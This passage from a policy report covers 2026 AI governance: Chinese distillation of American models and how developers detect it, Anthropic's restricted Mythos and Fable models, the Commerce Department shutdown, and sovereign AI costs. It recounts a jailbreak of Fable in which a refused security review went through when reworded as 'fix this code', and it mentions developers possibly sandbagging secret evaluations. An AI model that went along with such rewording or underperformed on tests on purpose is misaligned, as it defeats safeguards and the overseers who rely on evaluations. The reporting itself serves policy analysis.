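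China's commerce ministry replied to Kratsios with its own accusation. The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* quotes the ministry as saying that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models". The quoted statement doesn't name any of them. Several Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that permit distillation, so an American firm could have distilled their models without breaking any terms. That would support the ministry's point that the technique is normal, though it wouldn't excuse fake accounts. The ministry rejected the September advisory the day after it appeared, saying the advisory lacked a factual or legal basis.

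American developers trained their own models on text from across the internet, often without asking the people who wrote it. Just Security calls this an obvious counterargument to its own case for sanctions.

### What Chinese researchers put in writing

Some of the best evidence comes from a November 2026 Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation in China had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use.

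The Shanghai researchers with the 10,750 examples had started from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 a team from the same Shanghai university and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate AI agents. All three groups were open about what they were doing. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

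Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to put cheap models into factories, but don't tell companies to copy American ones. In talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the copying might be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but promised nothing. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator which kinds of distillation are allowed, according to a Reuters source.

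An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. The papers can't show who is right, because they mostly describe improvements to models that already existed.

### Customers in Singapore

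Chinese companies can also get American models openly. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had obtained AI services from OpenAI and Google through their subsidiaries in Singapore. The Pentagon had already put all three on its list of Chinese military companies, but the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, notes that export law didn't stop a subsidiary from buying access to a model.

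The three big American developers restrict access to their models differently. Google allows use in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that ban distillation. OpenAI accepts some Chinese-owned customers in countries where it thinks it can enforce its rules, and in June it suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Anthropic refuses subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are.

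OpenAI and Google know who these customers are and can watch what they do. A subsidiary that loses its account may turn to a reseller that hides its identity. But a known customer can still save the answers and send them to its parent company, and the seller may not notice if the requests look like normal work. Anthropic's stricter policy avoids that risk but turns away some honest customers, and it evidently didn't keep Alibaba out.

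### What a developer can do

A developer's first defence is to look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic's February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is normal for a programmer, so the copying becomes visible only when someone links the accounts through their payments, timing and similar prompts. The companies reached Claude through resellers that run large numbers of false accounts and mix the copying with other customers' requests. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts at once, so closing a few had little effect.

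Anthropic said in October that its newer detection system wrongly flags legitimate use less than 0.1 per cent of the time (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). If that rate is per request, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day could still wrongly flag up to 100,000 of them.

Developers can also hide a model's reasoning. Claude's API returns it encrypted, but distillers found ways to make the model reveal it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a change that blocks one common method by checking that the customer hasn't altered earlier parts of a conversation. The check applies to all accounts on the two newest models, but only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several others. Honest customers may have to rewrite software that shortens long conversations. According to Zhou, Anthropic says its measures together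 cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. That reduction may not last, and distillers can still train on the final answers.

The September advisory recommended a more aggressive defence, which is to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them. Anthropic had already been criticised for something similar in June, when users learned that Fable had hidden limits. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the limits as a defence against distillation, while *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes company documents that refer more broadly to the development of frontier models. Researchers complained that secretly weakened answers could spoil their experiments. Anthropic apologised and said it would openly send suspected distillation requests to a weaker model. Users now know when this happens, but distillers can use the same notice to test which requests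 get through.

Identity checks are of limited help because resellers use stolen identities and access keys. Checking every small customer thoroughly would also drive some of them to competitors. The Atlantic Council suggests tracing the whole chain of resellers and owners instead, as investigators do with spyware companies that move between countries. That seems more promising than checking everyone's identity, though it needs cooperation from places such as Singapore.

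No developer can stop this copying alone. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff switched from Fable to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. By early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Toner told the Senate that company lawyers, fearing antitrust claims, were still limiting how much the companies shared, and asked the Justice Department to publish guidance. In its memorandum, the White House promised to share the government's own information too. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, found these promises reasonable but weak, and noted that the memorandum didn't mention chip controls, which he considers America's most effective tool.

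### Sanctions and the missing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies whose copying amounted to theft. By mid-October the government had not added any company to the list for distillation, according to Zhou.

Copying is hard to stop partly for legal reasons. A developer can sue for breach of its terms of service, but suing a company in China is unlikely to achieve much. A court might not treat answers that a developer sells to the public as trade secrets. Just Security suggests that a charge of unauthorised computer access may better fit the use of false credentials, but the accused would have to come within reach of an American court. It recommends instead adding the company to the US Entity List, which requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens national security or foreign policy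 interests, and then imposing financial sanctions if the copying continues.

Zhipu's record is a reason to doubt that listing alone would work. BIS put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, and Anthropic says Zhipu was distilling Claude in June 2026. A listing makes chips harder to get, but it doesn't stop a company from opening accounts under false names. Sanctions on the resellers might do more, because each reseller serves many companies. China could answer either step by restricting rare earth exports again.

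Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, with Moolenaar as a co-sponsor. It would direct the government to identify foreign entities that use "improper query-and-copy techniques" and sanction them through the Commerce Department's blacklist. The department can already list such companies, so the bill would mainly make it harder for a president to overlook them during trade talks. Officials would still have to distinguish large customers who are copying models from those who are just using them heavily. Toner warns against measures aimed only at distillation, since they could divert investigators from other threats, such as Chinese hackers who use American models for attacks.

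### How long a lead lasts

Even if all these defences worked, a closed model would still lose its advantage once someone published the weights of an equally good model. Estimates of how long this takes are fairly similar, although they measure different things.

| Source | What it compares | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
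| UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 | Open and closed models generally | 4 to 8 months |
| Just Security | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | About 7 months |
| DeepSeek on its V4 model, April 2026 | V4 and the best models available | 3 to 6 months |

If a new closed model can find flaws that no earlier model could, defenders have perhaps half a year to repair them before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. That period could be shorter if a hostile state steals the weights or buys access through a reseller, or longer if copied models do well on familiar tests but worse on unfamiliar work.

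These delays already include whatever distillation contributed, so they don't show how long the lead would be without it. The defences that American companies introduced in 2026 could help show this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that, according to one person familiar with Z.ai's plans who spoke to Reuters, better safeguards partly caused the delay to the company's next flagship model. But an American rule on overseas computing took effect in the same month and could also slow Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defences should mostly affect updates between major releases, while a shortage of computing power should mostly affect the large training runs behind new flagship models. If updates slow down before flagship releases do, distillation probably mattered a good deal.

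## Who may use the strongest models, April to December 2026

A developer can also protect a model by letting very few people use it. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking to release to the public. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says only a few dozen organisations could test it, including cyber security vendors, large technology companies and the US government.

### Companies as gatekeepers

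Anthropic chose the organisations itself and called the programme Project Glasswing. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the partners as trusted and their work as defensive, and mentions Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An excluded company could not tell from this description how to qualify.

The choice makes sense if the aim is to repair common software before hackers have a similar model. Microsoft can fix a flaw in Windows once and protect every hospital that installs the update. But a hospital that runs its own unusual software gets no such help with it. A security vendor inside the programme may also find flaws that its competitors outside can't.

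On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It controlled Mythos 5 mainly by choosing who could use it, and gave access to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, which was the same underlying model with extra safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who got slightly past the limit would still not reach anything dangerous.

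OpenAI divided access in a similar way in September. The public version of its GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. By then the government had shown it could overrule a developer's choice of users.

### The executive order of 2 June

A week before Fable's release, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to work with developers to design a voluntary review of new models. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The developer and the government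 then choose those partners together.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, although some summaries describe them as a period before public release. The release to partners may come weeks or months earlier, so officials could see a model long before the public does. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump dropped that draft after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies in competing with China.

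The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order didn't define a covered frontier model and that a major developer could decline to take part. Three days after signing the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for releasing such a model. R Street and other critics later treated this as a promise that the government would not require licences. The wording is narrower than that because it does not limit the government's powers under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

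### The directive of 12 June

The American government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. A person close to Anthropic said officials had also approved the release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way round the safeguards. CEPA (2026), a think tank on US-European relations, describes their method. They took open-source code with known security flaws, added new code with deliberate flaws, and asked Fable to review it for security problems. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

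The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to act and received no technical details. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concerns with the White House. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, rents computing power to it and competes with it. At a House hearing in July, Kessler, the head of BIS, would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

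At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. According to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could apply for licences through the same website as other exporters.

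A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, or a company incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa as well as a customer in Toronto. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, because an account shows an email address and an IP address, and a user can easily disguise the second. So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night, including the Americans whom the order did not mention. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its other models would keep working.

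The loss also affected people without Anthropic accounts, because companies had built the models into their own programs, which sent requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to search their sales and programming tools for such connections, because a foreign employee could unknowingly reach a controlled model through them. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data. If it collects enough, it may be able to obey a similar order in the future by cutting off only foreigners.

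### How access came back

More than 80 cyber security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department the next day. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and what would persuade him to restore access (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

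On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable, but it returned first because officials knew who would be using it. Fable stayed blocked. Anthropic had decided who could use its strongest model in April, but it was now working from a list that Lutnick said he could change "at any time".

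Four days later Lutnick announced that the licence requirement no longer applied to either model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes him as citing BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by them. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, to lend staff and computing power for government tests, and to report serious weaknesses quickly.

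The government kept a say over who could use Mythos even after it dropped the licence requirement. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving the model to more Glasswing partners, at home or abroad. In July, National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* noted that only approved American institutions could use Mythos.

### Whether using a model is an export

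Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

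Section 744.22 targets particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says is-informed letters usually deal with sales to particular buyers, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter didn't say how a Canadian law firm's use of Fable would help Chinese or Russian intelligence. A defender of the order could answer that spies don't register under their own names, so a narrower rule would have been easy to evade.

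The harder problem is that Anthropic doesn't send the model anywhere when someone uses it through the API. The letter called this use an export when the customer was abroad. For foreign customers in the United States, it relied on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to their home country. Both claims require Anthropic to transfer something controlled. An employee who works directly with the weights probably does receive controlled technology, but an ordinary customer never sees them.

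BIS had said much the same about other software. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that using a program on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no source code or other technology. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In 2016 BIS added that potential access to technology is not a release of it.

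The government could reply that a language model is different because rivals can copy part of its ability through distillation, as Anthropic itself had complained. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, compares distillation to recovering a program's source code, which programmers write, from its object code, which computers run. Engineers can sometimes do this with great effort, yet the deemed export rule leaves out object code. The essay concludes that the possibility of distillation shouldn't make answering a question a deemed export either.

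Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain controlled items. If software for cyber attacks is one of those items, an answer that explains how to build it might count as technology. This argument solves the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it covers only dangerous answers, whereas the letter controlled the whole model, including its help with contracts and homework. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible but the facts murky.

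In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use of controlled items, but the Senate had not passed it when Lutnick sent his letter. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. That is fair evidence, but one chamber's vote in 2026 can't settle what a 2018 law means.

The four House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's requirements for consulting other departments and notifying the public before it treated the models as an emerging technology. In July Kessler said no interagency review had taken place. He argued that an is-informed letter doesn't need one, although a licence application does go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

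The letter had a strong legal basis as applied to people who handle the weights, but a weak one for nearly everyone else, given how BIS had explained the rules for years. But judges often defer to the government on national security, so it might still have won in court.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

A customer's lawsuit nearly forced a decision on the directive. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software around Fable. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington to have the directive cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that a model's answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on economic sanctions protects from government bans.

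Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from her firm, Spencer Fane, attributes the dismissal to the end of the embargo.

*Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore produced no ruling on whether using a model is an export. Anthropic negotiated over the directive instead of suing, and HSF Kramer thought other companies might get faster results that way too. Negotiating may be good advice for a company that needs its product back, but it leaves BIS free to use the same theory again. If a customer sues next time, access may also return before a judge can rule.

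### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 is a good argument for acting quickly. The company says Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable is the same model underneath, so only its safeguards kept hundreds of millions of people from using those abilities, and Anthropic admits it probably can't make any safeguards perfect. If a company with Amazon's expertise reports a way round them, officials can't tell immediately whether it is trivial. A foreign intelligence service could use a serious one within hours, long before the government could write and publish a rule.

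Anthropic accepted part of this. Days before the letter, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, but he also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. Mayer Brown doubted the letter's legal theory but thought the fear of foreign military intelligence had some basis in the public record.

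However, this particular bypass may have given attackers nothing from Fable that they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic tested eight others, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all eight could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert, read the research paper behind the dispute and concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity". She wasn't a wholly independent judge, because Anthropic had given her the paper, but she had nothing to do with building the model.

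Anthropic's comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, not what a more determined attacker could have got by the same route. The company says the technique gave access to routine defensive work and that nobody had found a "universal" bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Kessler said the government makes its own assessments through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI's findings would help settle the dispute, but Lutnick never published an assessment to support his letter.

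The shutdown also hurt the people the government wanted to protect. Defenders find flaws, repair them and check the repairs every day, and it is very hard to write a filter that permits this work but blocks attackers, who also need to find flaws. When Fable returned, the stricter classifier that had ended the dispute made it somewhat less useful to defenders. Nationality was also a poor test of danger. As the R Street Institute points out, the order did not stop an American from questioning the model and sending the answers abroad.

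No published standard explained why Lutnick acted against Fable and not against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same flaws. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, so some observers suspected it was meant to punish the company. There is no direct evidence of this, and the government soon asked OpenAI to limit a release as well.

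A pause of a day or two while experts examined Amazon's report would have been easy to defend. Keeping Fable off for more than two weeks is much harder to defend, because by then Anthropic had answered with specific tests and the government had said almost nothing about its own.

Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for such findings, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same, but it might score high for ease because it took only a simple request. Officials would still decide how much each score counts, but they would have to say which one worried them.

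### Government review before release

On 26 June, the day some organisations got Mythos back, OpenAI announced that it would release its next models to a limited group first. It said it was doing this at the government's request and had told officials which partners would take part. HSF Kramer cites reports that the model was GPT-5.6. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks. Axios reported that OpenAI had also told the government that such reviews were not sustainable.

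The review that Trump had ordered in June was not yet ready. Officials presented a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies at the White House on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only companies that might take part would see it. The companies agreed to the arrangement, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered, where the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be.

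One reason to keep the tests secret is that developers who knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay under the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to how long a review takes or how a developer can challenge the result. Smaller companies suffer most from the secrecy. A large developer with staff in Washington can ask what officials expect, while a start-up might not learn that its model is covered until it is ready to launch.

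### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended but didn't sign. Many customers use the signatories' models through those two companies' clouds.

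Each signatory agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, including in cyber security and biology, and to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team, and then an outside auditor or evaluator, is to check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. None of these four layers concerns who may use a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness.

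Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, though the text says that its measures might later become law.

On the same day, Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around 1 February 2027. The Justice Department launched its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says its job is to keep foreign states, criminals and fraudsters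 from compromising American AI.

*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), published by the Czech news site iDNES.cz in early December, says the companies agreed to the first deadlines for carrying out the accord after meeting officials again. They undertook to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want the independent oversight committees to meet by 31 January 2027.

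### Which duties are binding

These measures had very different legal force in December 2026.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order of 2 June | Federal agencies, while developers may choose to take part | In force |
| Commerce letter of 12 June | Anthropic, with criminal and civil penalties | Lutnick withdrew it on 30 June |
| Review framework of August | No developer that stays out | In use, but unpublished |
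| White House accord of 29 September | Nobody who can be taken to court over it | First deadlines at the end of the year |
| Diffusion Rule's control on model weights | Exporters of the controlled weights | BIS never enforced it and removed it on 19 November |

The change in the last row removed the most obvious alternative to secret letters. The Diffusion Rule had set a published threshold for model weights, which any developer could compare with its own training run. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS deleted this control in November, when it formally repealed the rest of the rule. In June, Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS could publish the technical features that worried it and control models through a temporary category in the regulations. Every developer would then have known where the limit was.

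A developer that skips the voluntary review breaks no rule. When Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked at the July hearing how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". BIS can still send another is-informed letter without notice, and the company that receives it must obey at once, even if it later disputes the letter's legality.

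## What states without frontier developers can do, June to December 2026

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, governments outside the United States could not switch them back on. Many already wanted sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can keep using if a foreign government or company cuts off access. Politicians quickly cited the shutdown as proof that their countries needed it, but much less new funding followed than their speeches suggested.

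### What governments said and what they paid for

France reacted fastest. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a 2027 presidential candidate, as saying that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". On 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from the Paris developer Mistral AI. He added that the intelligence agency DGSI had also chosen a French supplier (Kim, *Mythos Export Controls?*, 2026). The next day President Macron pursued a different remedy at the G7 summit in Evian. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes talks on letting "trusted partners" abroad use the American models.

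The European Union's largest project is a plan for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. The EU announced the plan in February 2025, before the shutdown, and opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* divides the headline figure of €30 billion into €10 billion of public money and €20 billion that the EU hopes private investors will add. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the sum committed at about €1 billion. Most of the EU's own share depends on its next long-term budget, which governments have not yet agreed.

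Eighteen of the 27 member states had also pledged a total of about €3 billion, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. France, Denmark, Poland and the Czech Republic offered €100 million each. The Dutch government had said in March that its budget had no room for the plan. At the prices Woodward and Rogoyski give, these pledges and the EU's €1 billion would together pay for roughly one cluster of 100,000 chips. Bids were due by 12 November, winners were to be chosen early in 2027, and the gigafactories were to start operating within 18 months of that (Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026)).

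The former armed forces minister Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. Most of the British funding was also older. A £500 million fund for domestic AI firms opened in April, and the government had already promised £2 billion to expand public computing. A £1.1 billion hardware plan published in June includes a £750 million supercomputer, but not until 2030.

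India had started even earlier. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), India has 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country, and many of them followed a summit it hosted in Delhi in February. Canada published its national AI strategy the week before the shutdown.

### Whether Washington was aiming at its allies

Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the June order was a security measure and that Europeans were wrong to call it a "kill switch" against them. He teaches law in Grenoble and had criticised the order for sorting people by nationality. According to press reports he cites, American officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. They had no quick legal way to stop Americans using an American product, because the main emergency powers law requires a threat from abroad and the Defense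 Production Act is mostly about making companies produce things. Export law was available, and it distinguishes people by nationality. Christakis points out that European regulators would have faced pressure to act after a similar warning.

This is convincing about the shutdown itself, which cut off users in Ohio as well as in Lyon. It explains less of what happened two weeks later, when Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of American organisations while allied banks and hospitals waited. That decision doesn't show hostility to allies either, but it does show that a government deciding in a hurry who may have a scarce defensive tool will probably serve its own country first.

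Washington's motive affects which remedy could work. If it acted in June out of security concerns, allies could agree procedures with it that would make the next such episode less damaging. If Washington had wanted to coerce its allies, it would have had little reason to keep such an agreement.

### What a middle power can control

Woodward and Rogoyski divide sovereign AI into separate capabilities and give order-of-magnitude cost estimates for them. The table combines these estimates with their figures for chips, data centres and training.

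| Layer | What a middle power can control | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | The ones it already has, but not the next delivery | $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 |
| Data centres | Location, operator and power supply | Close to $40 billion per gigawatt |
| Weights of a new frontier model | The model, until better ones overtake it | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, perhaps $1–3 billion by late 2027 |
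| Weights of an adapted open model | Its own copy | Under $10 million |
| Hosting | Who uses the model, and when | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Data | Who may see it and train on it | Modest, mainly legal work |
| Staff | Training and hiring, but not whether people stay | Tens of millions of dollars a year for testing and skills |

The 2027 training estimate relies on a consultancy's projection, though an older trend from Epoch AI also points to more than $1 billion. Chips make up half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model, and research staff make up most of the rest, so already owning a data centre doesn't spare a government the expense.

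Chips are the layer where foreign dependence is hardest to avoid. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects, down from 52 per cent in the first edition in April 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The fall is weak evidence of independence, because the share of projects that disclose no foreign partner rose over the same months, and projects that name no supplier still have to buy chips. CNAS finds it hard to envision any computing project outside China that could soon do without American technology.

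It concludes that a government that builds a data centre to escape American cloud companies only shifts its dependence to another layer of the supply chain. That slightly understates the change, because a government that already has its chips would have years to find another supplier.

Few middle powers own computing on a scale close to that of the leaders. Britain's main public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 130 to 180. Chatham House notes that Britain therefore includes three tiers of computing in its plans: public machines, private machines in Britain, and partners' machines abroad. The government has much less power over the third tier in an emergency.

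Countries can still train useful models. The South Korean company SK Telecom led a state-backed project that used at most 1,536 Nvidia H200s for about 73 days, according to CNAS. That is no more than 2.7 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported for V3, and would cost about $5.4 million at the $2 an hour DeepSeek assumed. This estimate excludes the same costs as DeepSeek's. About 40 per cent of the model projects CNAS tracks now start from scratch, though all of these models are well behind the frontier. The canton of Ticino adapted one of them, Switzerland's Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and it beat one of Meta's models at the task.

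The most ambitious attempt outside the United States and China is Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model of about a trillion parameters released on 6 October 2026. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). A cluster of that size would cost between $114 million and $190 million at the prices in the table. In *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral AI announced a funding round of €3 billion, about as much as the 18 governments pledged for gigafactories.

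Hosting an existing model is cheaper because its developer has already paid for the training. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. At the same prices, one such installation costs $2–3 million, so $100 million would buy 30 to 50. Because each can answer many people at once, they might be enough for a government's sensitive work, but they wouldn't be enough for a national economy.

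A state controls data more fully than any other layer, since it can decide by law who may hold its health records or train models on them. Only 9 per cent of the projects in the CNAS index involve data. But neither data laws nor trained engineers ensure that a foreign model keeps running, and American companies can hire the engineers away.

### Testing the open-weight fallback

Kimi K3 is a good test of how much a ministry would lose if it had to switch from a closed American model to an open one. The American and British government AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3 jointly, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the weights.

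The first test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get towards building a working attack from a known flaw in V8, the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The test covers 41 flaws, and a model earns credit for each step towards full control. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, had scored 24, and the leading American models averaged 76.2 (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

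The second test simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers gave each model an initial foothold and a limit of 100 million tokens.

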